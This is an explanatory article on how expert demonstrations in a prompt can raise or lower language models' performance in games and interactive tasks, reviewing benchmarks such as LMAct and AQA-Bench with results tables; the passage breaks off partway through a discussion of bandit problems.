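# How expert examples in a prompt can worsen a language model's play in games, and what this means for measuring its abilities

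## Bare prompts, worked examples and how play is scored

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can play a game when its prompt describes the position and its continuation names a move. People often add expert moves to the prompt, expecting better play. Expert examples mostly help on written tasks such as translation or trivia questions, but results in games are mixed. In some experiments, most of them on models from 2024 and early 2025, correct expert moves left play unchanged or made it worse. This makes it harder for evaluators to judge from game scores what a model can do.

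Suppose a model playing O has to move in the tic-tac-toe position below. Numbers mark the empty squares, and X holds squares 1 and 9.

```
X | 2 | 3
4 | O | 6
7 | 8 | X
```

One version of the prompt contains the rules, this position and a request for the number of a square. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) includes a real prompt of this kind. The prompt states that three symbols in a row win and that a full board without such a row is a draw, defines a notation in which C1R2 means first column and second row, and lists each side's moves so far. This is enough information for the model to make a legal move, but anything about good play has to come from its training or from working through the moves that could follow.

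The other version adds three solved positions, with the squares numbered in the same way:

- X on 5, O nowhere: O takes 1.
- X on 3 and 5, O on 1: O takes 7.
- X on 1 and 2, O on 5: O takes 3.

All three moves are correct. Against a lone X in the centre, O needs a corner because an edge square loses to good play, and in the other two positions O stops X from completing a line. But in the current position X has no line to block, and the free corners are the losing squares. If O takes 3, X blocks at 7 and then threatens both 4 and 8, and O can cover only one of them. The edge squares 2, 4, 6 and 8 all keep the game drawn. A player who concluded from the added examples that O belongs in a corner would therefore lose this game.

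The position is only an illustration, and current models play tic-tac-toe well. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot in three games against a person, won or drew all of them, and chose optimal moves in the games observed.

### Terms

A bare prompt, also called a zero-shot prompt, contains only the instructions and the current position. A demonstration is a worked example consisting of one or more positions, each with the action an expert took. The expert is the player or program that supplied the moves, often a chess engine or an exact solver. A few-shot prompt adds a small number of demonstrations, and a many-shot prompt adds dozens or hundreds.

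Studies count examples differently. Each solved position above is a single move, whereas *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind benchmark of games and other interactive tasks, counts whole episodes, each a complete play from first position to last. Its chess games last 38 steps on average, so one demonstration can hold dozens of positions. Bare prompts also differ between studies. The *LMAct* prompt with no demonstrations does not state the rules, so the model has to recognise tic-tac-toe from the board, sometimes with a list of legal moves.

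A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every position. A model with a fixed prompt amounts to a policy, and changing the prompt can change the policy even though the model's weights (the numbers set by training) stay the same. Such a change in behaviour, caused by material in the prompt, is called in-context learning. The *LMAct* prompt opens with an explicit request for it, stating that the model can "identify a policy exposed by demonstrations and reproduce it in a new situation".

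Developers train a reasoning model to write out long reasoning before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI's o1 family, from 2024, is an early example. Ruoss and colleagues had to allow these models 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of output per move, compared with 2,048 for the others, because with much less they often ran out before naming a move. Examples in the prompt may also affect reasoning models differently. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that worked reasoning in the prompt lowered the scores of reasoning models, including some distilled from a larger one, on competition mathematics and the GPQA Diamond question set.

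### Why examples were expected to help

The expectation that examples help goes back to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with no examples, with one, and with as many as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, another question set, it rose much more, from 14.4% to 25.3% and then 41.5%. They suggested that the style of the WebQuestions questions or answers might have been unfamiliar to the model. The gap between the settings also tended to widen with model size, which gave people a reason to think that bigger models would benefit more from examples.

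Even then, Brown and colleagues noted that more examples are "usually but not always better". On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no example, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with many. They guessed that models need several examples before they recognise the fill-in-the-blank pattern. However, the prompt without examples used a different layout, which may have contributed as much as the example to the drop from 76.2% to 72.5%.

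An example of play can convey four things: the output format (an answer is a single number), the rules (players may take only empty squares), which features of the position matter (two X's in a line with the third square free), and good strategy (take that third square). How much of this is new depends on the rest of the prompt. In the tic-tac-toe prompt above, the instructions already give the format and rules, so the solved positions can add only features and strategy, and a model that knows the game well may need neither. In *LMAct*, the prompt doesn't include the rules, so the demonstrations may have to convey all four.

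Research on text tasks suggests that models pick up the easier items on this list more readily than the harder ones. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 models on classification and multiple-choice questions, by default with 16 examples each, and then replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points and remained well above those with no examples. The paper also divides an example into four parts, though they differ from the four listed here: the pairing of inputs with correct answers, the kind of input text, the set of possible answers, and the format. The last three accounted for most of the gain. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences, for instance, lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups.

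In a game, a strategy is a pairing of positions with moves. If models playing games also made little use of the pairing, expert moves would help about as much as random legal ones, and a model that already knew the format would gain almost nothing from them. This is a conjecture, because Min and colleagues tested no games and their largest model was GPT-3. Still, it is a reason not to treat a higher score with demonstrations as proof that the model has adopted the expert's policy.

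### The demonstration effect

Let J(k) be a model's average score over many episodes when its prompt holds k demonstrations. The demonstration effect is

J(k) − J(0),

with all else equal: the same instructions, the same layout, the same opponents and starting positions, and the same harness (the software that formats positions and passes moves to the game). The LAMBADA comparison fails this condition because the layout changed along with the number of examples.

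Ruoss and colleagues score tic-tac-toe at 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and average the scores over 100 games against an opponent that moves at random. Some of the starting positions cannot be won by force. Their expert, which plays perfectly, wins 85% of games and draws the rest, so it averages 0.85. Suppose a hypothetical model wins 60, draws 20 and loses 20 of its 100 games with a bare prompt, which gives an average of J(0) = 0.40. With three demonstrations it wins 50, draws 25 and loses 25, so J(3) = 0.25 and the demonstration effect is J(3) − J(0) = −0.15.

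A negative value applies only to the model, task and set of examples tested. It does not set an upper limit on the model's ability, and may mean only that those examples were a poor choice for elicitation, the search for prompts and settings that bring out a model's best performance.

### How the effect can be negative

The simplest case is an increase in illegal moves, either because the square is occupied or because the answer has the wrong format. The harness determines how such a move affects the score. Ruoss and colleagues replace each illegal move with a random legal one, even when the answer has the right meaning and only its format is wrong, and record how often this happens. In a task where the model steers a player across a grid towards a target, with positions given as coordinates, nearly all of o1-preview's actions were illegal once the prompt held two or more demonstrations,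 so its score in that condition mostly measured random steps.

A model's moves can also get worse while remaining legal. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) describes a tic-tac-toe game in which Gemini 2.0 Flash had a winning square open but played elsewhere. That example involved no demonstrations, but Ruoss and colleagues found some tasks in which play declined as demonstrations accumulated, which they called "in-context interference". They saw it when models controlled a simulated running cheetah and when they navigated a grid drawn in text characters. Based on their counts of illegal actions, they attributed the decline to increasingly poor legal actions, although o1-preview's decline on the text grid did track its illegal ones.

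The same decline appears outside games. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) reports that a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, sorted images into four categories with 94% accuracy when given no examples and 38% when given 64 correctly labelled ones. Its answers remained well formed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model, also showed a form of the decline, but some of the models Rostami tested did not.

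Finally, demonstrations make the prompt longer, and length can hurt performance whatever the added text contains. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded multiple-choice questions with irrelevant text to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the researchers masked the padding so that the model could not attend to it, which suggests that the distance between problem and question may itself be a cause. The effect varied widely. With 30,000 blank-space tokens as padding, GPT-4o lost 1 point on the same questions and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on a set of school arithmetic problems.

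Length differs in kind from the other two forms. Illegal moves and poor legal moves are things that an evaluator can count in the record of a game, whereas length is a possible cause of either. Finding it takes a control, such as a prompt in which meaningless text of equal length replaces the demonstrations. If F(k) is the average score with that filler, then

J(k) − J(0) = [J(k) − F(k)] + [F(k) − J(0)],

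where the first bracket is the effect of what the examples contain and the second the effect of their length. The split is approximate, because random text differs from real examples in more than meaning.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, proposes a random-text control of this sort, applied to the models' internal activity rather than to their scores. The few-shot prompts in those text-classification tests were five to eight times as long as the bare ones, but most models still improved, including nine of the ten that gave valid answers on news topics. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 58.3% to 55.9%. When Ovcharov blocked its attention to the examples but left them in the prompt, accuracy rose to 59.3%, which suggests that the examples' content, rather than their length, caused the drop. However, the drop amounts to about five answers out of 204 and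 could be chance. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), also outside games, finds that long context and distraction from the target problem both do harm. Cutting the number of retrieved examples to match the length of a shorter prompt restored accuracy to about 68%.

### Why games suit the question

In small games, a program can use minimax search to find the optimal moves, those that preserve the best result available. The search follows every continuation to the end of the game and assumes best play by both sides. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) uses minimax to check whether each move is optimal in tic-tac-toe and in Nim, a game of taking objects from piles. It leaves out positions in which every legal move is optimal, such as the empty tic-tac-toe board. Connect Four has too many continuations for an easy exact check, so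 the paper uses win rate for that game.

The two kinds of score can disagree. In the position at the start of this section, four of the six legal moves are optimal, so a player choosing at random would pass the minimax check two times in three. The final result against a random opponent is even less informative. Whether O takes the losing corner 3 or the sound edge 2, O threatens to win next turn, and a random X blocks only one time in five. In the other four cases O wins on its next move, and the game score doesn't reflect the mistake. If a demonstration taught a model to take that corner, most of the harm wouldn't show up in the game score until the model played a better opponent.

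Games also differ from question sets in that an early error changes every later position, whereas a wrong answer about one news article doesn't affect the next article. For example, a player who takes the corner against a competent X faces a lost position on the next move. A small change in a model's first moves can therefore produce a large change in J(k). Two prompts also soon lead the same model into different positions, so its later moves can no longer be compared like for like.

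The model's own moves usually stay in the prompt too, next to the expert's. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) finds that models make further errors when the prompt contains their own past errors, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Hiding older turns from Gemma3 12B improved its performance. The tasks were long runs of simple steps rather than games. Reasoning seems to protect against the effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger Qwen3 models were no less prone to it, but it disappeared when they wrote out their thinking before each answer.

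## Google DeepMind's test of expert demonstrations in six tasks

Ruoss and colleagues built *LMAct* to test whether language models can learn a policy from expert play shown in a long prompt. They released it in December 2024 and presented it in July 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They gave the models from 0 to 512 demonstrations, each a whole episode. The eight models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental and the reasoning models o1-mini, o1-preview and o1. In most cases the number of demonstrations made little difference to the score. In the other cases, more demonstrations sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it, and in one task whether they raised or lowered it depended on how the prompt described the board.

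### Tasks, experts and settings

The six tasks are tic-tac-toe, chess, crosswords, a grid world, the Atari game Phoenix and a simulated running cheetah. In the first four, a program supplies the expert's moves. Minimax search plays tic-tac-toe, the engine Stockfish plays chess, a program given the answers fills in the 7-by-7 crosswords, and a shortest-path program moves a player to a target on a 12-by-12 grid.

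For Phoenix and the cheetah, the team took recordings of trained agents from Gato, an earlier DeepMind project. They kept the 256 Phoenix recordings and 1,000 cheetah recordings that scored highest over the first 100 steps. The cheetah's physics simulator had changed since Gato, so before selecting the cheetah recordings, they replayed the recorded actions in the new version and scored them again.

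Each combination of model, task, notation and number of demonstrations got 100 test episodes. In every task except crosswords, the harness replaced any illegal action with a random legal one. The replacement then appeared in the model's own history, so a model that started with the wrong format soon had a correctly formatted action in its context.

The models o1-mini and o1-preview couldn't play Phoenix because they don't accept images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted at most 100 images at a time, and a single Phoenix episode can use that many. Only the Gemini models could take the longest prompts, of up to a million tokens, because GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview were limited to 128,000 tokens, and Claude and o1 to 200,000.

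The team also tested whether the prompt should list the legal actions and whether it should ask for chain-of-thought, a short written explanation before the action. They tried the combinations with one demonstration in the prompt, then used the best combination for each model, task and notation when they varied the number of demonstrations. The table shows the best scores from those trials, using text notations except in Phoenix.

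| Model | Tic-tac-toe | Grid drawn in text | Grid as coordinates | Crosswords | Cheetah | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.81 | 10.20 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.99 | 3.93 | 42.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.02 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 5.50 | 18.00 | 21.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Exp. | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 3.98 | 15.96 | 31.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 6.67 | 11.03 | 9.95 |
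| o1-mini | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 4.95 | 0.80 | – |
| o1-preview | 0.36 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 9.79 | 4.08 | – |
| o1 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.56 | 2.14 | 29.00 |

For comparison, the expert averages 0.85 in tic-tac-toe, 37.4 in the cheetah task and 459.9 in Phoenix. A perfect score in the grid world is 1, and the crossword scores of o1-preview and o1 are close to the score for a full solution.

### Tic-tac-toe

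The clearest gains came in tic-tac-toe with the board drawn in text. o1-mini and o1-preview scored 0.45 and 0.36 with one demonstration, improved with more, and matched the expert with 256. o1 was already close to the expert with one demonstration. The other five models had trouble beating a player that moves at random. They made few illegal moves on these boards, so their trouble came from choosing poorly among legal squares.

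It is less clear what o1-mini and o1-preview learned from the 256 games. Tic-tac-toe has only 765 distinct positions if rotations and reflections of a position count as one. At two or three expert moves per game, 256 games would show the expert's move in several hundred positions, many of them repeats. The test games began from different positions than the demonstrations, but later positions could still coincide. Part of the gain may therefore come from copying the expert's move for a position already in the prompt, which wouldn't carry over to a larger game.

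### Chess

The models played chess against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, which is rated at about 1300 and was further restricted to evaluating one position per move. They still lost nearly every game. With one demonstration, GPT-4o had the best score, −0.63, with the game written as a list of moves and no list of legal moves provided. The other models' best scores ranged from −0.79 to −0.96. More demonstrations had little effect in any of the four notations, which included two ways of writing out the board and an image of it.

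This shows that the demonstrations didn't help, but it doesn't rule out harm, because a score of −0.96 can hardly fall any further. The rate of illegal moves is more informative because it could still rise. The Gemini 1.5 models often proposed illegal moves, and did so more often as the number of demonstrations rose, even though the prompt usually listed the legal moves.

### Grid world in three notations

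In the grid world, the same expert routes appeared in three formats. The first was a text drawing of the board, with a word for each of its 144 cells ("wall", "tile", "player" or "target"). The second gave only the coordinates of the player and the target, and the third was an image.

With coordinates, the Gemini models improved steadily as demonstrations accumulated, and the two Gemini 1.5 models also improved with images. With the board drawn in text, most models got worse. The exceptions were o1, which stayed near perfect, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose score of 0.15 with one demonstration could not fall much further. The expert's routes therefore helped Gemini 1.5 Pro when they were written as coordinates but hurt it when they were drawn in text. Because the same expert supplied the routes in both formats, the quality of the advice can't explain the difference.

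One possible explanation is length, since a drawn board takes up far more of the prompt than two pairs of coordinates. But images are also long, at 258 tokens each for the Gemini models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro improved with images. Something about reading many drawn boards probably matters too, such as how the model's software splits a two-dimensional drawing into tokens. Ruoss and colleagues mention this risk but could not check it across all the models.

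o1-preview failed in another way. With coordinates and one demonstration, it scored at least 0.99 in the trials that fixed its settings. Its nearly total switch to illegal actions came with the second. The team had chosen the output limit of 8,192 tokens from trials with one demonstration, so if a longer prompt led o1-preview to reason for longer, the limit could have caused the collapse. That is a guess, but a rerun with a higher limit would settle it.

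### The cheetah and the crosswords

The decline with added examples is strongest in the cheetah task. At each step, the model receives 17 numbers for the body's position and velocity and must return six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. One demonstration helped every model except o1-mini. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with one, reaching roughly half the expert's score. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with two. Scores fell when the prompt contained more than two demonstrations.

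The fall is measured from the peak, so a model's score can fall and still be higher than it was with no demonstrations. In an invented example, a model scores 2 with no demonstrations, 18 with one and 8 with many. An evaluator who tested only the first and last of these prompts would report that demonstrations help, but would miss the best result.

One reason for the decline may be the length of each demonstration. At 23 numbers a step, an episode of 100 steps adds 2,300 numbers to the prompt, most of them with 16 or more digits. All the models except o1-mini still returned actions in a legal form, so the format was not their problem. The o1 models barely beat random actions in this task. The other models did much worse when the prompt asked for chain-of-thought reasoning, with Gemini 1.5 Pro's score falling from 18.00 to 1.26 and GPT-4o's from 11.03 to 0.72.

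Models can learn less from expert episodes in crosswords, because the answers to one puzzle are little help with another. A demonstration can usually show only the format and the procedure. Between about 40% and 90% of the models' entries were illegal, for example because the word had the wrong length or the model confused "Across" with "Down". The models that solved the puzzles best made the fewest such errors.

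### Repeated actions in Phoenix

Five models played Phoenix, a shooting game, from screen images. With one demonstration, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest, at 42.83, less than a tenth of the expert's average. Asking it for chain-of-thought reasoning cut its score to 6.16.

To see how often models repeated the same action, the team divided each episode into runs of identical actions and measured the length of each run. In more than 60% of its episodes, Gemini 1.5 Flash repeated one action nearly from start to finish, and the two other models in this analysis also had many such episodes. This is a problem in Phoenix because the player has to release the fire button before firing again, so holding it down produces a single shot.

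These episodes had no demonstrations in the prompt, so the expert's moves can't have caused the repetition. A more likely source is the model's own recent actions, which stay in the prompt as the game goes on. Ruoss and colleagues tested this in the grid world, with one demonstration, by deleting the model's past actions but keeping its past observations. Most models got worse; with coordinates and a list of legal actions, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.76 to 0.21. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the main exception, but only with images, where its score rose from 0.53 to 0.68.

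So the history seems to have been useful overall, even if it also encouraged repetition. But the test covers only the grid world, where repeating an action is often right. For example, a player six squares to the left of the target should move right six times. In Phoenix, repeating actions wastes nearly every shot, so removing past actions might have a different effect there.

### Copying a demonstrated episode

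A model might fail to benefit from a demonstration simply because it can't read the demonstration. To check this, the team put one episode in the prompt and then took the model through the same episode step by step. At each step, the model only had to find the matching point in the demonstration and copy the expert's action. The next position always came from the recording, whatever the model answered, so a mistake didn't change the later positions. The score was the share of actions that matched the expert's, averaged over 100 episodes.

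Most models did well in most tasks. The main exception was o1-mini, which couldn't replay crosswords at all and got much worse towards the end of chess games. o1-preview had serious trouble with the cheetah task. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed when tic-tac-toe boards were shown as images, and most models had trouble with the last few moves of chess games written as move lists.

For the models that passed, the result rules out the simplest explanation, that they couldn't read the notation or reproduce an action from it. GPT-4o, for instance, could replay a route on a grid drawn in text, but it got worse at finding its own routes as the prompt included more example routes.

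The control leaves other explanations open. It used one episode, so a model that passed could still have trouble finding the relevant episode among hundreds. The steps also came in their original order, so a model could pass by counting to the right step without comparing positions. Copying doesn't require judging which past position resembles the current one. In the real test, the exact position is often missing from the prompt, and the model has to decide which features matter before it can use an expert's move.

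### How the design affects the comparison

Because the *LMAct* prompt omits the rules, the version with no demonstrations gave the model unusually little information. In their lay summary, Ruoss and colleagues say that the only information in this setting comes from interacting with the environment. A board at least identifies the game, but the cheetah prompt gave only positions and velocities and didn't say that the goal was to run fast. Without demonstrations, a model could score low on the cheetah task because it didn't know the goal.

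This handicap makes demonstrations look more useful than they would if the prompt included normal instructions. The gain from the first cheetah episode, for example, may come largely from information that one sentence could have supplied. It also means that if a model does worse with demonstrations than without them, even with this handicap, that is strong evidence of harm. Comparisons between one demonstration and many are less affected, since both prompts contain at least one example of the task.

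The choice of settings also favours demonstrations. The team picked each model's prompt options with one demonstration present and kept them for the bare prompt, where other options might have worked better. In Phoenix, every model did best without a list of legal actions, so the bare prompt had no list either. In the cheetah task, the list was a sentence giving the action format, six values between −1 and 1. With one demonstration, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 18.00 without that sentence and 7.69 with it, but the sentence might have helped when there was no demonstration.

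The same procedure could exaggerate the peak at one demonstration. The best of four noisy scores tends to be partly luck, and the team chose the settings that scored best with one demonstration. This selection is unlikely to explain the whole decline with the cheetah, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with two. But the data do not show how much of the drop at higher numbers would have remained if the team had chosen settings separately for each number of demonstrations.

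The study also didn't test filler text in place of the examples, so it can't separate the effect of the examples' content from that of their length. The team didn't try replacing the expert's moves with random legal ones either. A random player's episodes would also reveal the format and which moves are legal, so the results can't show that the models used the expert's choices. The steady improvement at tic-tac-toe suggests that o1-mini and o1-preview did use them.

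The Google DeepMind researchers call their scores a lower bound on what the models can do, because small changes to the prompt could lead to higher ones. This applies only to the absolute scores, since a better prompt could either raise or lower the measured effect of demonstrations.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the six tasks on models from 2025 or 2026. Ruoss and colleagues made the code and expert episodes public, so others could run the tasks again, but their repository lists no results for later models. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) uses the *LMAct* tic-tac-toe environment to study reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights, so it doesn't repeat the test of demonstrations. It also describes the original result as showing that leading models barely beat a random opponent, which is fair for five of the eight models, but the o1 models reached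 the expert's level.

The nearest evidence on a current model comes from robot control. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 34 tasks, using 340 pairs of trials matched by task and layout. One demonstration did not improve the model's overall performance. The paper suggests that an example adds little when the model already understands the task and the hard part is moving precisely, but it notes that the demonstration's format, the longer prompt or chance could also explain the result. The demonstration could also have helped on some tasks and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged.

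*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 five human demonstrations in each of four robot tasks. Success was low at folding a cloth and closing a lid, but rose when the researchers added short segments that showed how to correct a failing movement. Every trial included demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't measure a demonstration effect in the sense used here. However, it suggests that successful episodes may lack examples of how to get out of trouble if the player rarely got into it.

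These robot results can't replace a rerun of the test. GPT-6 Astra already plays tic-tac-toe well with no help, so that task would leave little room for improvement, and the grid world was easy even for o1. Chess is more useful to rerun, because a model that wins some games and loses others with a bare prompt could play better or worse when given expert examples. The models of 2024 were too weak at chess to show either effect.

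## Other games in which expert examples lowered or raised scores

The prompts in *LMAct* left out the rules, so its results may not carry over to prompts with ordinary instructions. Seven other studies from 2024 to 2026 gave models examples of expert play in search puzzles, a card game, household tasks and other settings, and six of them compared scores with and without the examples. Models that scored close to zero without examples improved the most, and some models that already did well got worse.

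### Large gains from scores near zero

Examples changed scores most in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played entirely in text. The model types a command, such as one to open a fridge, reads the result, and repeats this until it has completed a task such as putting a clean apple on a table. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 55 of these tasks, 55 shopping tasks on a simulated website (WebShop), and 55 questions that require looking up several facts (HotpotQA). The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with a bare prompt and with a few examples.

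| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.91 → 83.64 | 81.82 → 70.91 | 29.09 → 27.27 |
| GPT-4o | 5.45 → 89.09 | 67.27 → 81.82 | 34.55 → 29.09 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.00 → 94.55 | 36.36 → 70.91 | 36.36 → 30.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.64 → 83.64 | 69.09 → 78.18 | 43.64 → 43.64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.91 → 89.09 | 83.64 → 76.36 | 29.09 → 30.91 |

GPT-4o completed 3 of the 55 household tasks in ALFWorld without examples and 49 with them. It probably already knew how to do tasks such as cleaning an apple. But ALFWorld accepts only commands in a set wording, so a sensible plan fails if it is worded differently. The examples show the accepted wording. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether the failures came from rejected commands or poor plans, but format is the more plausible explanation for a change this large.

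In ALFWorld, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, depended less on the examples than the other three models did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these two can reason from what they already know. But both are also newer, so reasoning may not be the cause. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, is the newest model that any of these studies tested both with and without examples.

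In WebShop, Llama 3.1 70B succeeded at six fewer tasks out of 55 when given examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at four fewer. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The differences in HotpotQA are smaller, at three questions or fewer.

A similar jump from zero occurred in Doudizhu, a Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, plays against two others and each side tries to run out of cards first. In *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. None of its moves matched the expert's with a bare prompt, but 21.18% did with several examples in the prompt. When the researchers replaced each answer with the possible action whose text was most similar, the share rose to 42.65%.

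That replacement changes how the harness reads an answer but not the model, so many of the remaining mismatches were probably errors in the form of the answer. Some of the extra matches may be luck, because a player with few possible moves will sometimes pick the expert's move by chance. Wang and colleagues report no such figure for the bare prompt, so it is unclear how much of the 42.65% depends on the examples.

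The model also played 100 games as landlord against each of two programs. Examples raised its wins from 0 to 12 against the weaker program, RLCard, and from 0 to 3 against DouZero, though three wins could be chance. In the same role, DouZero won 90% of its games against RLCard and 43% against itself. The examples therefore helped the model win some games but left it far below the expert's level.

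*ComboBench* (2025) tests seven models, the newest from 2024, on 262 scenarios from four virtual-reality games. Given a goal, such as taming a horse, each model writes out the headset and controller movements needed to reach it. With five examples, all seven models improved at putting steps in the right order. GPT-4o's score on this measure rose from 0.015 to 0.228, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.010 to 0.236.

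The benchmark compares each step of these instructions with the step at the same position in a reference answer by experienced players, and no one ran the instructions in the games. If a model splits the first action into two steps, all its later steps can be compared with the wrong ones. Examples show the model how finely to divide an action. People who received the same input as the models scored lower than GPT-4o with five examples in three of the four games, which suggests that the score depends heavily on matching the style of the reference answers. Most of the gain from examples is therefore probably due to format.

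### Mixed results in search games

Search games show losses more clearly, because some models could already play them well. *AQA-Bench* (Yang, Zhao and Xie, 2024) tested 13 models from 2023 and early 2024. In one game, the model guesses a number and learns whether the target is higher or lower. In two others, it explores a network of nodes and learns each node's connections when it gets there. One of these games requires depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up. The other requires breadth-first search, which visits every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on.

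The bare prompts explained these two procedures. Each game also had a story version, for example about exploring caves, that didn't name an algorithm. The examples were seven complete games played by the optimal algorithm, and each model then played 400 test games of up to 20 moves. Yang and colleagues report the share of nodes that a model failed to reach. The table instead gives the percentage it visited, without and with the examples.

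| Model | Depth-first | Breadth-first | Breadth-first, cave story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 42 → 61 | 40 → 35 | 24 → 42 |
| Vicuna-7B | 35 → 63 | 16 → 32 | 28 → 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 → 86 | 76 → 61 | 73 → 52 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66 → 84 | 48 → 39 | 23 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 37 → 86 | 12 → 14 | 11 → 13 |
| Llama2-13B | 66 → 50 | 35 → 43 | 45 → 44 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34 → 84 | 19 → 77 | 36 → 73 |
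| Mixtral-8x7B | 53 → 80 | 86 → 52 | 85 → 61 |
| Llama2-70B | 67 → 86 | 72 → 54 | 70 → 40 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60 → 82 | 55 → 64 | 62 → 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 → 64 | 89 → 88 | 73 → 73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 → 98 | 100 → 100 | 88 → 89 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 → 98 | 94 → 97 | 90 → 95 |

Two small models' scores on four separate sets of test games stayed within about two points of their average, so one-point differences are not meaningful, but the larger ones are real. In depth-first search, examples helped nearly every model that had room to improve; the exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-13B. In breadth-first search, examples hurt five of the open models. The three that lost most, Mixtral, Llama2-70B and Mistral-7B, were the best open models without examples, and they also lost most in the cave version.

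One explanation is that examples help a model that hasn't grasped the task and disturb one that has. Yang and colleagues also summed the share of nodes left unvisited after each move, which gives a rough idea of how long games lasted. Mistral-7B's total in depth-first search without examples was only 2.72, so most of its games probably ended with an invalid reply within a few moves. The examples seem to have kept it playing. Vicuna-13B's total in breadth-first search without examples was 15.61, which means that it made at least 15 moves per game on average. Yet it reached only about three of the 15 nodes, so it must have kept returning to the same few. With examples, it reached about 12, and this gain seems to come more from better strategy than from correctly formatted replies.

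The losses may also have more than one cause. Mixtral's total with examples, 11.34, implies at least 11 moves per game. It found only about eight nodes, so it wasted several moves on nodes it had already found. Llama2-70B's total fell even though it found fewer nodes, which suggests that invalid replies ended its games sooner. Both explanations are inferred from averages and could be checked against a log of individual moves.

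Breadth-first search may be more vulnerable because the model has to keep track of a growing list of nodes to visit. The test networks all start at node 0 and label their nodes with plain numbers. If the example networks do the same, the model could mistake a link between nodes 3 and 7 in an example for a link in the current game. No one has tested this, but giving the example nodes different names would be an easy check.

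The researchers also replaced each wrong move in the current game with the expert's correct move and let the game continue. Even Llama2-7B became more accurate as correct moves accumulated, although accuracy sometimes fell again late in a game. The expert's moves in the current game can't introduce links from another network, so the improvement fits the idea of a mix-up, but later moves may also be easier.

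In the number game, DeepSeek-MoE-16B had the maximum error without examples, probably because it never gave a usable guess. With seven examples, its error fell to 2% of the range. Gemini Pro already found the target without examples, but less directly. With examples, the share of its guesses that followed binary search, which halves the remaining range each time, rose from 0% to 43%. This is among the clearest signs of a model adopting an expert's strategy, but the range was the same in every game, so Gemini Pro could have copied the opening guess from the examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed binary search in about 1% of its guesses with or without the same examples.

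One example was sometimes worse than none. The Llama2 models did much worse in the story version of the number game after a single example, then gradually improved with more. Gemini Pro's performance dipped similarly in breadth-first search. Yang and colleagues suggest that examples with many turns are harder to use than the single questions and answers in ordinary few-shot prompts, but they didn't test this directly.

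### Examples added to detailed instructions

Two other studies gave the model detailed instructions even in the bare prompt. Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, used bandit problems, named after slot machines. The player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and has to balance trying uncertain options against repeating good ones. The expert was an algorithm called UCB, which at step t picks the option a with the highest value of

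μ(a) + α√(log t / N(a)).

Here μ(a) is the average reward from option a so far, N(a) is the number of times the player has chosen it, and α sets the weight on exploration. The second term is a bonus for options the player has rarely tried.

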